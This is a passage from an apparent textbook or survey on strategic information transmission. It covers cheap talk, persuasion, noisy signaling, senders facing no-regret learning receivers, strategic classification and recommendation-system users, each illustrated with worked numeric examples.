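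As leader, she does better by announcing that she will say "A" in two thirds of the cases where A is true and stay silent in all others. When she is silent, the probability of B is 0.75, which is just low enough for the client to play safe. Her payoff rises to 0.73, while his falls from 1 to 0.83. Without commitment, she would deviate from this policy by saying "A" whenever A was true, to get 1 instead of 0.6, and her silence would then reveal B.

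### Who gains

The table compares the sender's best Nash equilibrium with the equilibrium in which she leads. The exception is the first adviser, who appears twice because the choice of Nash equilibrium matters there. The rows for the driver and the operators show costs, so lower is better, and the other rows show payoffs. In the driver and operator examples, the state is uniform between 0 and 1.

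| Example | Sender: Nash, leading | Receiver: Nash, leading | Who gains from sender leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, b = 0.1 (costs) | 0.041, 0.010 | 0.031, 0 | Both |
| Toll-road operator, a = 0.7 (costs) | 0.063, 0.030 | 0.083, 0 | Both |
| Toll-road operator, a = 0.3 (costs) | 0.130, 0.130 | 0.083, 0.083 | Neither |
| Prosecutor and judge | 0, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.7 | Sender only |
| Think tank and lawmaker | 1, 1.67 | Same in both | Sender only |
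| First adviser, compared with babbling | 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.75 | Neither |
| First adviser, compared with naming the state | 0.1, 1 | 1, 0.75 | Sender, at the receiver's expense |
| Second adviser | 0.65, 0.73 | 1, 0.83 | Sender, at the receiver's expense |

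## Noisy channels and repeated messages

The driver uses no resources to send a report, and the service receives exactly what she sent. A sensor that reports by radio, however, uses more power to send stronger signals, and interference distorts them.

Suppose a residents' association owns a roadside sensor. It observes the delay m, measured in tens of minutes above or below the average, and transmits a signal of strength x. The service receives y = x + w, where w is random noise, and publishes the estimate u. The costs are

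(m + b − u)² + λx² for the association,

(m − u)² for the service.

The parameter λ is the weight on signal power in the association's cost. Because that cost now depends on x, this is a signaling game and no longer cheap talk. Sarıtaş and colleagues solved it for the case where the state and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variances V and W. In the running example, V = W = 1, λ = 0.25 and b = 0.4, so delays typically vary by 10 minutes and the association wants the estimate to be 4 minutes too high.

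### Padding that reaches a limit

Consider policies that are straight lines: x = Am + C for the association and u = Ky + L for the service. Given the service's line, the association's best signal balances a better estimate against the cost of power:

K(m + b − L − Kx) = λx, which gives A = K/(K² + λ) and C = A(b − L).

Given the association's line, the service's best estimate is the average state given y. For normal variables this is also a line, with

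K = AV/(A²V + W) and L = −KC.

Combining the four equations gives

K² = √(λV/W) − λ and C = Kb/λ.

In the example, K = 0.5, A = 1, C = 0.8 and L = −0.4. The association sends m + 0.8, and the service halves what it receives and subtracts 0.4. The only other informative equilibrium with straight-line policies is the one in which the association reverses the sign of its signal and the service reverses it back.

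The driver's cheap talk game had no equilibrium with constant padding, because she always wanted to add 3 minutes more than the service subtracted. Here padding uses power. On average the estimate lies b below what the association wants, so the association gains 2Kb from one more unit of signal, which raises the estimate by K. It loses 2λC from the extra power, and the two are equal when C = Kb/λ.

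The equilibrium requires both noise and a penalty on signal power. Without the penalty, the association amplifies its signal to offset the service's discount for noise, the service discounts again, and the slopes keep changing. If there is no noise, the association shrinks its signal to save power and the service scales it back up, and this also repeats without end.

### What the leader saves

If the association leads with x = Am + C, the service subtracts whatever C it announces. The association's cost is then

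VW/(A²V + W) + b² + λA²V + λC².

The constant C appears only in the last term, so the association sets it to zero. In the example, the best slope is A = 1, the same as in the Nash equilibrium, because the bias affects only the constant in both games. The service therefore learns the same amount in both games, with an error of 0.5.

| | Signal | Service's error | Association's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
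| No signal | 0 | 1 | 1.16 |
| Nash, straight lines | m + 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.07 |
| Association leads | m | 0.5 | 0.91 |

The gap of 0.16 is λC², the power the association uses on a shift that the service subtracts. The association cannot avoid this by dropping the shift on its own, because the service would still subtract 0.4 and its estimates would be too low. The value of commitment is at most 0.16, because some Nash equilibrium with curved policies might give the association a cost below 1.07.

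A curved policy could not help the leader. Information theory limits how much a signal of average power P can convey through this kind of noise, so the service's error is at least V/(1 + P/W) under any policy. The straight-line policy achieves this minimum error, and Sarıtaş and colleagues conclude that it is the only sender-led equilibrium.

Even a leader sends a weaker signal than would be best for the two players together, because its own cost includes the power it uses but not the service's gain. Minimizing the sum of both costs requires a slope of about 1.35 and lowers the total from 1.41 to 1.24. It also doubles the highest price of power at which a signal is worth sending.

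### Cheaper signals can hurt the sender

One might expect the association to gain when power gets cheaper. As leader it does, but in the Nash equilibrium a lower price also invites more padding. The general costs are

2√(λVW) − λW + b²√(V/(λW)) in the Nash equilibrium,

2√(λVW) − λW + b² when the association leads.

The last term of the Nash cost grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The table varies the price and keeps the example's other numbers. Sending nothing always costs the association 1.16.

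| Price λ | Service's error, both games | Nash shift C | Association's cost, Nash | Association's cost, leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 12 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

The association would be better off in the babbling equilibrium, where it sends nothing, at prices below 0.04 or between 0.64 and 1. If the bias exceeds half the standard deviation of the state, the association prefers babbling at every price. The service always prefers the informative equilibrium.

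Sarıtaş and colleagues infer that the players may end up in the babbling equilibrium even when an informative one exists. To get there, both players would have to change their expectations together. If only the association changed, by switching off its sensor at λ = 0.01, the service would still expect a shift of 12 and would read the missing signal as a delay 36 minutes shorter than average. The association's cost would rise from 1.79 to about 17.

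### The threshold and its correction

The price of 1 in the last row is a threshold, which in general equals V/W, the variance of the state divided by the variance of the noise. At low power, each unit of signal power reduces the service's error by V/W and adds λ to the association's cost, so a leader facing a price of V/W or more sends nothing. The Nash equation gives the same threshold for straight lines, because √(λV/W) − λ is positive only when λ is below V/W.

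Sarıtaş and colleagues originally claimed that no informative Nash equilibrium exists at or above the threshold, even with curved or randomized policies. They based the proof on the information-theoretic limit. In a footnote to their later paper on dynamic games, they acknowledge that this argument is valid for the Stackelberg game but not for the Nash game, and they refer readers to Sarıtaş (2018), in *Signaling Games in Networked Systems*, for the details.

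The argument fails in the sensor example. The limit implies that at or above the threshold, any informative equilibrium leaves the sender no better off than silence. A leader would therefore choose silence, and the receiver would adjust. Without commitment the receiver does not adjust, so an informative equilibrium can exist even when it leaves the sender worse off than silence, as in the first row of the table. The corrected claim is that above V/W a leader never sends information, and no informative Nash equilibrium uses straight-line policies. The argument leaves open whether one with curved policies exists.

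A state with several coordinates weakens other conclusions too. Sarıtaş and colleagues give a four-coordinate example with two informative straight-line Nash equilibria. The leader's best policy also need not be a straight line.

The toll-road operator wants the estimate to equal a fraction a of the true delay. With noise, its choice is also no longer all-or-nothing. Munif and colleagues show that an operator who leads sends a signal only if a is above 1/2 and the price of power is low enough. By the same calculation as before, the price must be below (2a − 1)V/W. With a = 0.7, V = W = 1 and a price of 0.25, the operator sends a weak signal and the service's error is 0.79. A sender with a = 1, like the association, would reduce the error to 0.5.

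### Cheap talk over several days

Suppose the driver, whose messages are free and arrive intact, now reports every day. If she leads, her cost is still the service's squared error plus b², summed over the days. In their paper on dynamic games, Sarıtaş and colleagues conclude that she still reveals everything every day, regardless of how the delays on different days are related.

Without commitment, the last day resembles a single meeting, because no later day remains on which anyone could reward or punish the sender. She can use her memory of past delays at most to randomize, which does not help her in equilibrium. Her last report is therefore quantized.

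On earlier days, the message can also determine which equilibrium the players use the next day. Suppose the driver reports on two days, with b = 3 and independent delays between 0 and 30 minutes. If she says "light" today, the players use the two-message equilibrium tomorrow, and if she says "heavy", they babble. Her expected loss tomorrow is 84 if they babble and 36.75 otherwise, so saying "heavy" today raises it by 47.25.

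The boundary between the two words moves from 9 minutes to 12.15, and the service's typical error today falls from 5.3 minutes to 4.6. The same threat also supports three messages on the first day, which a single meeting would not allow at this bias. Their intervals are 7.8, 5.1 and 17.1 minutes long, and either of the two higher messages leads to babbling tomorrow. Both players lose over the two days because the accuracy lost tomorrow outweighs the gain today. These are still equilibria, so a proof about the first day cannot assume that its messages have no effect on the second.

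Sarıtaş and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the single-day game has a maximum number of intervals and only finitely many equilibria for each number. The driver's expected future loss can then take only finitely many values across today's messages. Messages that lead to the same future loss must still produce estimates more than 2|b| apart, so the reports on every day are quantized. The driver's delays are uniformly distributed, which satisfies the assumption.

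The result also depends on each day bringing a new, independent delay. Roadworks might instead cause one fixed delay that the driver reports on every day. For a fixed state like this, Golosov, Skreta and co-authors constructed Nash equilibria in which the receiver eventually learns the state exactly, if the bias is small enough.

Their result is compatible with a quantized last report. Sarıtaş and colleagues explain that the earlier messages sort the possible states into groups whose members lie far apart. If the driver has already conveyed that the delay is either 5 or 20 minutes, a bias of 3 gives her no reason to lie about which, since claiming 20 when the truth is 5 would far overshoot the 8 she wants. Her last report therefore reveals the exact delay, even though it has only two possible values.

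The difficulty is in the earlier days. A driver with a 5-minute delay would rather join the group "6 or 21", because she could then end up with an estimate of 6. The play before the last day has to offset what she would gain from that lie. A driver who leads doesn't need this and reveals the delay on the first day.

Sarıtaş and colleagues prove that even when the state has several dimensions, no Nash equilibrium of a single-round game reveals it completely if it can fall in every region of the space, however small. If the sender revealed everything, two of the receiver's estimates could be arbitrarily close together in the direction of the sender's bias, and the sender would prefer the one further along.

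### Noisy signals over several periods

When signals are noisy and costly, a persistent state makes information last. Let the delay on one day be g times the previous day's delay plus a new random component. A signal sent today then also improves the estimates on later days. For a sender who leads, Sarıtaş and colleagues replace the threshold V/W with the largest, over all days, of

(V/W)(1 + g² + g⁴ + …),

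where V and W are that day's variances and the sum has one term for each day from then to the end.

With variances of 1, g = 0.8 and three days, the threshold is about 2.05. At a price of 1.5, an association that transmits only once would send nothing, but one that leads for three days sends a signal on the first day. Below the threshold, its best policy is again a straight line. For the Nash game with any number of periods, they show that straight lines are best responses to straight lines. This does not establish that an informative equilibrium exists, because babbling policies are also straight lines. For two periods, they also work out when straight-line policies can be informative. None are if the price is above (1 + g²)V/W in the first period and above V/W in the second.

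The problem is harder when the receiver does not know the bias. In a single round with a free and noiseless channel, a leader does best to mix part of her private bias with the state in her message, so that the receiver cannot separate them. In a second round, the first message may help him do so. If the state and the bias decay at the same rate, the first message helps him predict only the mixture she will send next. If they decay at different rates, the first message is a different mixture of the current state and bias, so he can learn more about each by combining the two messages.

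Sayin, Akyol and Başar (2016), in *On the Structure of Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Gaussian Signaling Games*, concluded that unless the two rates are equal, a leader restricted to linear policies should add random noise to her earlier signals. They soon revised this in the paper with their example of the compromised controller, where they note that the earlier analysis had not completely solved the problem and prove that the leader needs no added noise. No policy does better for her than sending, in each period, fixed linear combinations of that period's state and bias.

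The proof resembles the method used in the prosecutor's case, which chooses the posteriors before the test. The leader's expected cost depends only on the variances and covariances of the receiver's estimates, which form a matrix for each period. This matrix is smallest when the receiver relies only on earlier messages and largest when the leader reveals everything. Minimizing the cost within these limits is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve, and some linear policy attains the minimum.

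The periods have to be solved together, because what the receiver learns in one period limits what the sender can hide in later ones. If the receiver knows the bias, this trade-off disappears and both players pursue the same objective.

The result requires commitment. In their earlier paper, Sayin and colleagues prove that with a private bias and free messages, no Nash equilibrium in linear policies exists without added randomness. Whatever linear policy the receiver uses, the sender can scale her signal so that the estimate equals the state plus her entire bias, and a receiver who expects this discounts the signal.

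### Players who disagree about the odds

Players with the same goal can also conflict if their priors differ. *Quadratic Signaling with Prior Mismatch at an Encoder and Decoder* (Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) studies this case by setting the bias to zero and giving the players different priors. If messages are free and arrive intact, the disagreement does no harm as long as both players consider the same states possible, because the sender can name the state and the receiver can believe her, with or without commitment.

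When the channel is noisy and there is a penalty on signal power, the prior matters because it determines how much the receiver trusts the signal it gets. In a straight-line Nash equilibrium, only the receiver's prior matters, because the sender picks the best signal for each state as it occurs, however often she expects that state. The threshold becomes the receiver's V divided by W. Kazıklı and colleagues state this threshold only for straight-line equilibria, in keeping with the correction.

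A sender who leads has to consider both priors. Suppose she believes that the state has variance 1, the receiver believes it has variance 4, the noise has variance 0.25 and the price is 2. The price is below the Nash threshold of 16, so an informative Nash equilibrium exists. In it, the receiver multiplies the noisy signal by 1.9 because he expects the state to vary widely, and this amplifies the noise. Under the sender's prior, her expected cost is 1.27, compared with 1 if she sent nothing and he ignored the channel. If she leads and is restricted to linear policies, she commits to sending nothing.

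Disagreement about the prior also means that a straight line is not always the leader's best policy. Kazıklı and colleagues consider a sender who believes the variance is 6.25 and a receiver who believes it is 0.25, with noise of variance 0.25 and a price of 1.5. The sender's cost is 6.25 if she stays silent, 6.12 with the best straight line, and 5.90 with a signal of fixed strength that conveys only whether the state is positive or negative. In their simulations, such signals beat the best straight line when the two priors were very different.

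They also give a reason why a leader might avoid a curved policy. If both players had the same prior, her best policy would be a straight line, so announcing anything else would alert the receiver that his prior is wrong or that her goals differ from his. For normal priors, Kazıklı and colleagues prove that the leader's cost approaches its value under a shared prior as the two priors converge, so assuming a common prior when the two differ slightly causes only a small error in the estimated cost.

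## Informants and a platform that learns from their reports

A traffic service that checks drivers' reports against measured delays can learn how they report and correct for it. The service then responds to the drivers' reporting policy as a follower would, although neither side has committed to anything. Researchers study this by modelling the receiver as a learning algorithm and asking what a sender can gain against it.

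### What a no-regret learner does

In round t the receiver gets a message xₜ and takes an action uₜ, and the state mₜ determines its payoff v(mₜ, uₜ). Its *regret* after T rounds is the payoff it missed by not using the best single rule throughout:

max over rules ρ of Σ [v(mₜ, ρ(xₜ)) − v(mₜ, uₜ)].

A rule ρ assigns one action to each message, and the maximum is attained by the rule that is best in hindsight. Suppose a judge reaches 700 correct verdicts in 1,000 cases and would have reached 720 by always following the prosecutor's reports. Her regret is 20, or 0.02 per case.

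A *no-regret* learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, whatever the sender does. Its average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run it does about as well as the best fixed rule. Many simple algorithms achieve this, typically with regret that grows with the square root of T, so four times as many rounds halve the average.

All of them need some feedback on how the receiver's actions turned out, such as measured delays.

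### Leading without an announcement

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a player who faces a no-regret learner can secure nearly her Stackelberg payoff by playing the same well-chosen policy in every round.

In the game with rows Top and Bottom, a row player who commits to playing Top just under half the time gets close to 3.5 per round, against 2 in the Nash equilibrium. Suppose she plays a million rounds against a column player who learns, and she plays Top with probability 0.49 in each. Right is worth 0.51 to him and Left is worth 0.49, so every time he plays Left he adds 0.02 to his regret. If his total regret is at most 1,000, he can play Left in at most 50,000 rounds, or 5% of them. She averages 1.49 in those rounds and 3.49 in the others, so she averages at least 3.39 overall.

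She can improve on this by making his mistakes more expensive. If she plays Top with probability ½ − ε, she gives up ε in every round, but each mistake now costs him 2ε. With an average regret of r, he errs in at most r/(2ε) of the rounds, and each error costs her 2. Her total loss per round is at most

ε + r/ε,

which is lowest at ε = √r, where it equals 2√r. In the example r is 0.001, so she should play Top about 47% of the time, and she gets at least 3.44.

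The general proof has the same two steps. First, the leader shifts her optimal policy slightly so that the response she wants becomes strictly best for the learner. Second, the bound on his regret limits how often he can choose anything else. The shift is possible if none of the learner's actions is *weakly dominated*, meaning that no mixture of his other actions always does at least as well. This condition fails for a judge who regards prison and death as equivalent.

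### Cheap talk becomes persuasion

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, extended the argument to senders who know the state. In each round of their model, the sender does not commit, and the receiver chooses how to react to each message without seeing the sender's policy. Cheap talk and persuasion normally differ only in whether the sender can commit, so here they become the same repeated game. The sender can get nearly the persuasion value, which is his payoff as a committed leader.

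In a single case, the prosecutor wins no convictions without commitment and 60% with it. Suppose he now tries thousands of cases before a judge who learns afterwards who was guilty, and her regret is at most one correct verdict per 1,000 cases. He never describes his methods, but he follows a fixed policy of reporting "guilty" for all 300 guilty defendants in every 1,000 and for about 275 of the 700 innocent ones. If the judge ignored these reports, she would get about 25 fewer verdicts right per 1,000 cases, far above the limit on her regret. She can therefore disregard at most about 4% of his "guilty" reports, so he wins convictions in at least 55% of cases.

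If the prosecutor reported 300 innocent defendants as guilty, as in the optimal policy with commitment, the judge could acquit everyone without regret. So the prosecutor has to give up some convictions to leave a margin, just as the row player does.

If U\* is the persuasion value, Lin and Chen's general bounds are

sender's guaranteed average payoff ≥ U\* − c₁√(regret/T),

sender's highest average payoff ≤ U\* + c₂(swap regret/T).

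The constants are larger when some state is rare or when some action is never much better than the others. The next examples explain *swap regret*, a stricter measure of the receiver's mistakes. The square root in the lower bound is unavoidable because, for any sender strategy, some learning algorithm causes the sender a loss of that order. The bounds can still be loose. For the prosecutor, the lower bound is only 25%, while a direct calculation gives 55%. If the judge's swap regret is also at most one verdict per 1,000 cases, the upper bound is about 61.5%.

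These results count every round equally, so they describe what a patient sender can obtain and don't apply to a driver who passes through town once. A prosecutor about to retire could report "guilty" for everyone in his last week, and the judge would go on convicting until she noticed.

### When the sender gets more than the leader's payoff

Low regret gives the receiver limited protection, because it compares the receiver only with fixed rules. Consider a service that publishes each report minus last month's average padding. Drivers who want the estimate to be 3 minutes too high gain nothing from constant padding once the service has caught up. But if they all add 3 minutes in January, 6 in February, 9 in March and 12 in April, the map is always 3 minutes too high, because the service is always a month behind. Their cost is 0, compared with 9 if they lead with a constant policy.

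The service's squared error is 9 on every report. The best single correction for those four months, 7.5 minutes, would have produced an average squared error of 11.25, so the service has no regret relative to fixed corrections. But each time it subtracted some number of minutes, it would have done better to subtract 3 more.

Swap regret measures mistakes of this kind. It is the extra payoff the receiver could have earned by replacing each action it took after a given message with another, using the same replacement every time it took that action. Deng and colleagues prove that if the receiver's average swap regret goes to zero, the sender cannot do better than the Stackelberg payoff in the long run. Lin and Chen prove the same for senders with private knowledge. This holds even if the sender knows the learning algorithm and changes policy over time.

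Many popular algorithms have low regret but not low swap regret because they are *mean-based*, meaning they almost always choose the action with the best total record so far. An example adapted from Lin and Chen shows how a sender can exploit this. States A and B are equally likely. The receiver can bet on A, which wins 0.1 if the bet is right and loses 1 if it is wrong, bet on B, which wins 1 or loses 1, or abstain and get 0. The sender gains 2 if the receiver abstains in state B, loses 2 if the receiver abstains in state A, and gets 0 if the receiver bets.

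A sender who commits cannot profit here, so the persuasion value is 0. The receiver abstains only if he thinks B is no more likely than A, and the sender then expects to lose at least as much as she gains.

Over 4,000 rounds with a mean-based receiver, she can earn about 1,800:

- For the first 2,000 rounds she says "red" in state A and "blue" in state B. The receiver learns to bet accordingly, and she earns nothing.
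- She then swaps the two words. After "red", bets on A have a record of +100 and now lose every time, so the receiver gives them up after about 100 rounds. Bets on B have a record of −1,000, which takes the remaining rounds to recover. He therefore abstains about 900 times, always in state B, and she gains 2 each time.
- After "blue", bets on B have a record of +1,000, which lasts almost to the end. He keeps making them, and she gets 0.

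The receiver finishes with a total of 0, and no fixed rule would have given him more. But if he had bet on B in the 900 rounds when he abstained, he would have won 900. (In Lin and Chen's printed payoff table, the action that corresponds to betting on B costs the sender 2 in state A, which would cancel her gain. Their calculation uses 0, as here.)

Deng and colleagues found the same effect in a game without messages, where the leader earns about 1 per round although her Stackelberg payoff is 0. They also proved that a learner with only two actions cannot be exploited this way, because low regret then implies low swap regret. The same therefore holds for a judge who can only convict or acquit and who learns separately for each kind of report.

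### Learning what the learner wants

The row player needs to know that the column player becomes willing to play Right when Top is no more likely than Bottom. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) proved in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that a leader who lacks such knowledge cannot, in general, acquire it during play.

The obstacle is that a learner can bluff. Suppose a column player would accept Top up to 80% of the time, which would be worth 3.8 to the leader, but behaves as if his limit were 50%. To find out, she has to play Top more often, say 70% of the time, and see how he responds. If she tests him in a fixed share of rounds, she loses heavily against a player whose limit really is 50%, because each test lowers her payoff by about 1.8. If she tests only in a vanishing share of rounds, bluffing lowers his payoff by a vanishing amount per round, so he still counts as a no-regret learner.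 He also has a reason to bluff, since he earns more when she plays Top less.

Zhang and colleagues construct two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For every strategy of the leader, some no-regret learner makes her fall short by a fixed amount per round in one of the games. She could steer the learner in either game if she knew which one she was in, so she falls short because she lacks that information.

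She needs to know only the points at which the learner's best response changes, not his exact payoffs. Multiplying all his payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change those points. Because a good enough estimate with a margin for error suffices, she can explore for some rounds and then settle on one policy.

A leader who knows how the learner updates can estimate the learner's limit. Suppose the learner has two actions and always moves towards the one that would have done better in the last round. The leader can play Top half the time, see which way the learner moves, and then repeat the test at the midpoint of the half of the range that contains the limit. Ten such tests locate the limit to within 0.001. Zhang and colleagues prove that this works when both players have two actions. They also give a method for learners who use a standard gradient-style algorithm with known step sizes.

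A published goal spares the drivers most of this trouble, since it tells them the traffic service's payoff.

### When both sides adapt

So far the sender has kept to a plan while the receiver learned. When both adapt, the slower side leads, as in the spam filter example. Zrnic and colleagues prove that this holds even when the agents are no-regret learners. If the platform is the faster side, the agents' losses already include its reaction, so agents with no regret about their own choices end up with the policy a leader would choose.

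Zrnic and colleagues found that, in two standard prediction problems, both the platform and the agents do at least as well when the agents lead as when the platform leads.

In one example, a lender uses linear regression on a single score to predict how well applicants will repay. The true scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and in this simplified version they equal the quality the lender wants to predict. Each applicant can inflate their score by up to 2. The lender multiplies the score it sees by a slope θ, and its loss is half the average squared error. If all applicants add μ, the lender's best slope is 1/(1 + μ²), and the applicants' average gain in predicted quality is μθ.

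| | Inflation μ | Slope θ | Lender's loss | Applicants' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Applicants lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the lender leads, applicants take the slope as given and inflate as much as they can, so the lender has to choose a low slope. When applicants lead, they know that inflation will make the lender trust scores less, so they inflate by only 1. If applicants could inflate by at most 1, the two outcomes would be the same.

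The example depends on the lender being limited to multiplying the score. If it could also subtract a constant, it would remove the inflation completely, as the traffic service does with constant padding, and its loss would be 0 whichever side committed first.

In the other problem, logistic regression, the platform estimates the probability that each person belongs to a desirable class, and only people outside that class can alter their data. Subtracting a constant would then penalize the honest group as well. Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides again do at least as well when the agents lead, whatever the original data. In simulations with 100 data points, both sides did strictly better with the agents leading when the desirable class was 10% or 50% of the population and people could alter their data by up to 2 units. The difference disappeared when the class was 90% of the population,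 or when people could alter their data by only 1 unit.

Agents lead only if they act together, as with the 10,000 drivers. In the lending example, an applicant acting alone would face a slope of 0.5, so he would gain 1 by inflating his score by 2 but only 0.5 by inflating it by 1. If all applicants reason this way, inflation returns to 2 and the slope to 0.2.

### Several informants who lead together

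Several informants with different aims can also commit before the same receiver acts. *Value of Information in Games with Multiple Strategic Information Providers* (Velicheti, Bastopcu and Başar, 2023) combines Nash and Stackelberg equilibria in this setting. The senders commit to their policies at the same time, each taking the others' policies as given, so they play a Nash game among themselves. The receiver sees all the policies and best-responds, so the senders together lead a Stackelberg game. One of the paper's motivating examples is Twitter's community notes feature, in which volunteers with different views comment on posts that may be misleading.

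No sender can take back information that another has given. If one sender reveals everything, the others lose nothing by doing the same, so full revelation is always an equilibrium, even if all the senders would prefer to hide something.

Other equilibria reveal less. In one of the paper's examples, a receiver wants to estimate a number z. Sender A wants the estimate to equal z + θ_A, and sender B wants it to equal z + θ_B. Both senders know all three numbers, and the receiver knows none. In the table, the three numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and costs are squared errors.

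| | Receiver's error | A's cost | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A reports | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.28 |
| A and B minimize their joint cost | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| A and B compete | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Full revelation | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If A were the only sender, it would send z + 0.62θ_A, as in the earlier example with a private bias. B cannot take this information away from the receiver, but it can send another combination of the three numbers that pulls the estimate towards its own target. In the competitive equilibrium in the table, both senders disclose both combinations, so the receiver would still learn both if either sender stopped reporting. Exchanging the roles of A and B gives a second equilibrium of the same kind.

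The receiver's error is half as large when the senders compete as when they cooperate. Velicheti and colleagues find that competition also helps the receiver in their general model, where the state can have many dimensions.

More informants do not always help. Farokhi and colleagues, who also treat their sensors as leaders, give each sensor a bias that only it knows. They construct an equilibrium in straight-line policies in which the receiver's estimate gets worse as the number of sensors grows. If the sensors copy one another's policy instead, the estimate improves with their number. This result does not rule out other equilibria in which additional sensors help.

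Adding learners on the receiving side creates a different difficulty, because Deng and colleagues' argument requires a learner whose best response depends only on the leader. Suppose two navigation services read the same reports, and each loses more customers by disagreeing with the other than by being wrong. If both always publish 15 minutes, neither regrets it, because a service that changed its estimate alone would disagree with the other. A driver could then report consistently for years without changing either estimate.

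There is also no leader if the informants and the platform all run no-regret algorithms. Their average play then approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action in every round. This is a weaker concept than Nash equilibrium. To lead, an informant has to stop adjusting to the platform's latest behaviour.

### Users and recommendation algorithms

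Users of a music or video service report to it through what they play, skip and like. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models these users as leaders and the algorithm as a follower that maximizes the time they spend. In the model, a user decides deliberately whether to start an item, but impulse determines how long she stays.

One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while she works, but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens to the singer for 30 minutes and to calm music for 10, and a session with the singer is worth 0.8 to her while one with calm music is worth 1. Most users in this illustration want the singer, so the algorithm starts with him.

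If she refuses the singer once, she gets nothing from that recommendation, but she has shown that she is not one of the majority. The algorithm switches to calm music from then on. She loses 0.8 now and gains 0.2 on every later recommendation, so refusing pays only if she looks more than five recommendations ahead, including the current one. In general, if the item she prefers is worth r_b and the tempting one r_a, her horizon has to exceed

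r_b/(r_b − r_a).

The closer the two items are in value, the further ahead the user must look. If the singer were worth 0.95, the user would need a horizon of 20. A user with a shorter horizon still leads the game, but her best policy is to accept what the algorithm offers. If enough users share her taste, the algorithm plays calm music from the start and she doesn't need to look ahead.

Shirali shows that a slightly costly signal helps. Suppose the service adds a "not what I want" button, and pressing it lowers the listener's payoff by 0.05. She can press it and still accept the singer up to about a third of the time without making him the more profitable choice for the algorithm. She therefore gives up less enjoyment to signal what she wants, and the required horizon falls from 5 to about 3.9.

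The model assumes that the algorithm knows the users' strategies, which Shirali justifies by the amount of data that platforms collect. It also assumes that users understand how the algorithm will respond. The results show how patient users would need to be to lead, but not whether real users are that patient.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their behaviour to influence future recommendations. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657. Each participant used a purpose-built music player for two five-minute sessions, and could like, dislike, skip or replay songs.

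The researchers told a random half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they randomly divided participants into three groups. They told one that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the third group no such information. The player in fact chose songs at random for everybody, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in what people heard.

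Participants who expected the algorithm to track likes and dislikes used them for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who expected it to track listening time. The promise of personal recommendations added 3.6 likes and dislikes, 3.0 quick skips and 6.9 other clicks on the player's controls, and it shortened the time people spent on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to tell the algorithm more.

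The effect of the information is harder to interpret, because some participants may have just done what the instructions seemed to ask. Cen and colleagues argue against this explanation because participants who were told only about listening time used likes and dislikes less than the group without information, although their instructions never mentioned those buttons. But if people had been using the information to get better recommendations, it should have mattered more to those who expected to receive recommendations, and the researchers found no clear sign that it did.

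The experiment also tested only the senders' side of the relationship. Participants who learn what an algorithm tracks and adapt to it are responding to a rule, as followers do. They could lead only if the algorithm changed in response to them. Because the songs were random, the experiment could not show whether participants would have anticipated such changes. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they definitely behave strategically on the platforms they normally use. Some ignore content they like to avoid seeing too much of it, and others keep separate accounts for different moods.

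## When the platform commits to a rule first

A platform that publishes a fixed rule can choose it by anticipating how its informants will adapt. The best rule is the one that minimizes the service's cost after the driver's best response is substituted into it. This is the method that solved the sender-led game, with the roles exchanged.

A driver who knows the rule can choose among the estimates it allows. She picks the one closest to m + b and sends a message that produces it, so choosing a rule means choosing which estimates to offer. Economists call this *optimal delegation*, because the receiver effectively lets the sender decide within limits. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) describes it as cheap talk, except that the receiver commits in advance to an action for each message.

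### The best menu for one informant

Let the state again be uniform between 0 and 1, with b = 0.1. If the service offers every possible estimate, the driver always gets m + 0.1, so her loss is 0 and the service's is 0.01. That is already less than a third of the service's loss in the best Nash equilibrium.

The service can improve on this at the top of the range, where a driver with m = 1 would choose 1.1 although no delay is that long. Suppose it refuses to publish anything above a cap c. Drivers with m below c − b still get their ideal estimate, which costs the service b² each time. All the others choose c. The service's expected cost is

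b²(c − b) + ∫ (m − c)² dm, with m running from c − b to 1,

which equals b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3. Its derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², so the best cap is c = 1 − b, or 0.9.

At that cap, the service's cost is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.0087. The driver's cost is zero when m is below 0.8. Above that, she misses her ideal by m − 0.8, so her expected cost is 8b³/3, or 0.0027.

In the driver's game, the service publishes whatever the driver reports, up to 27 minutes. A driver with a 10-minute delay reports 13, and one with a delay of more than 24 minutes reports 27. The service could instead announce that it will add 3 minutes to each report and publish the result, up to 27. Drivers would then report the truth, and the map would look the same.

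The service would not gain by leaving out some estimates below the cap as well. If it leaves a gap of width w between two permitted estimates, drivers whose ideal estimate falls in the gap choose the nearer edge. They still overstate by b on average, but their choices follow the true delay less closely, which adds w³/12 to the service's loss.

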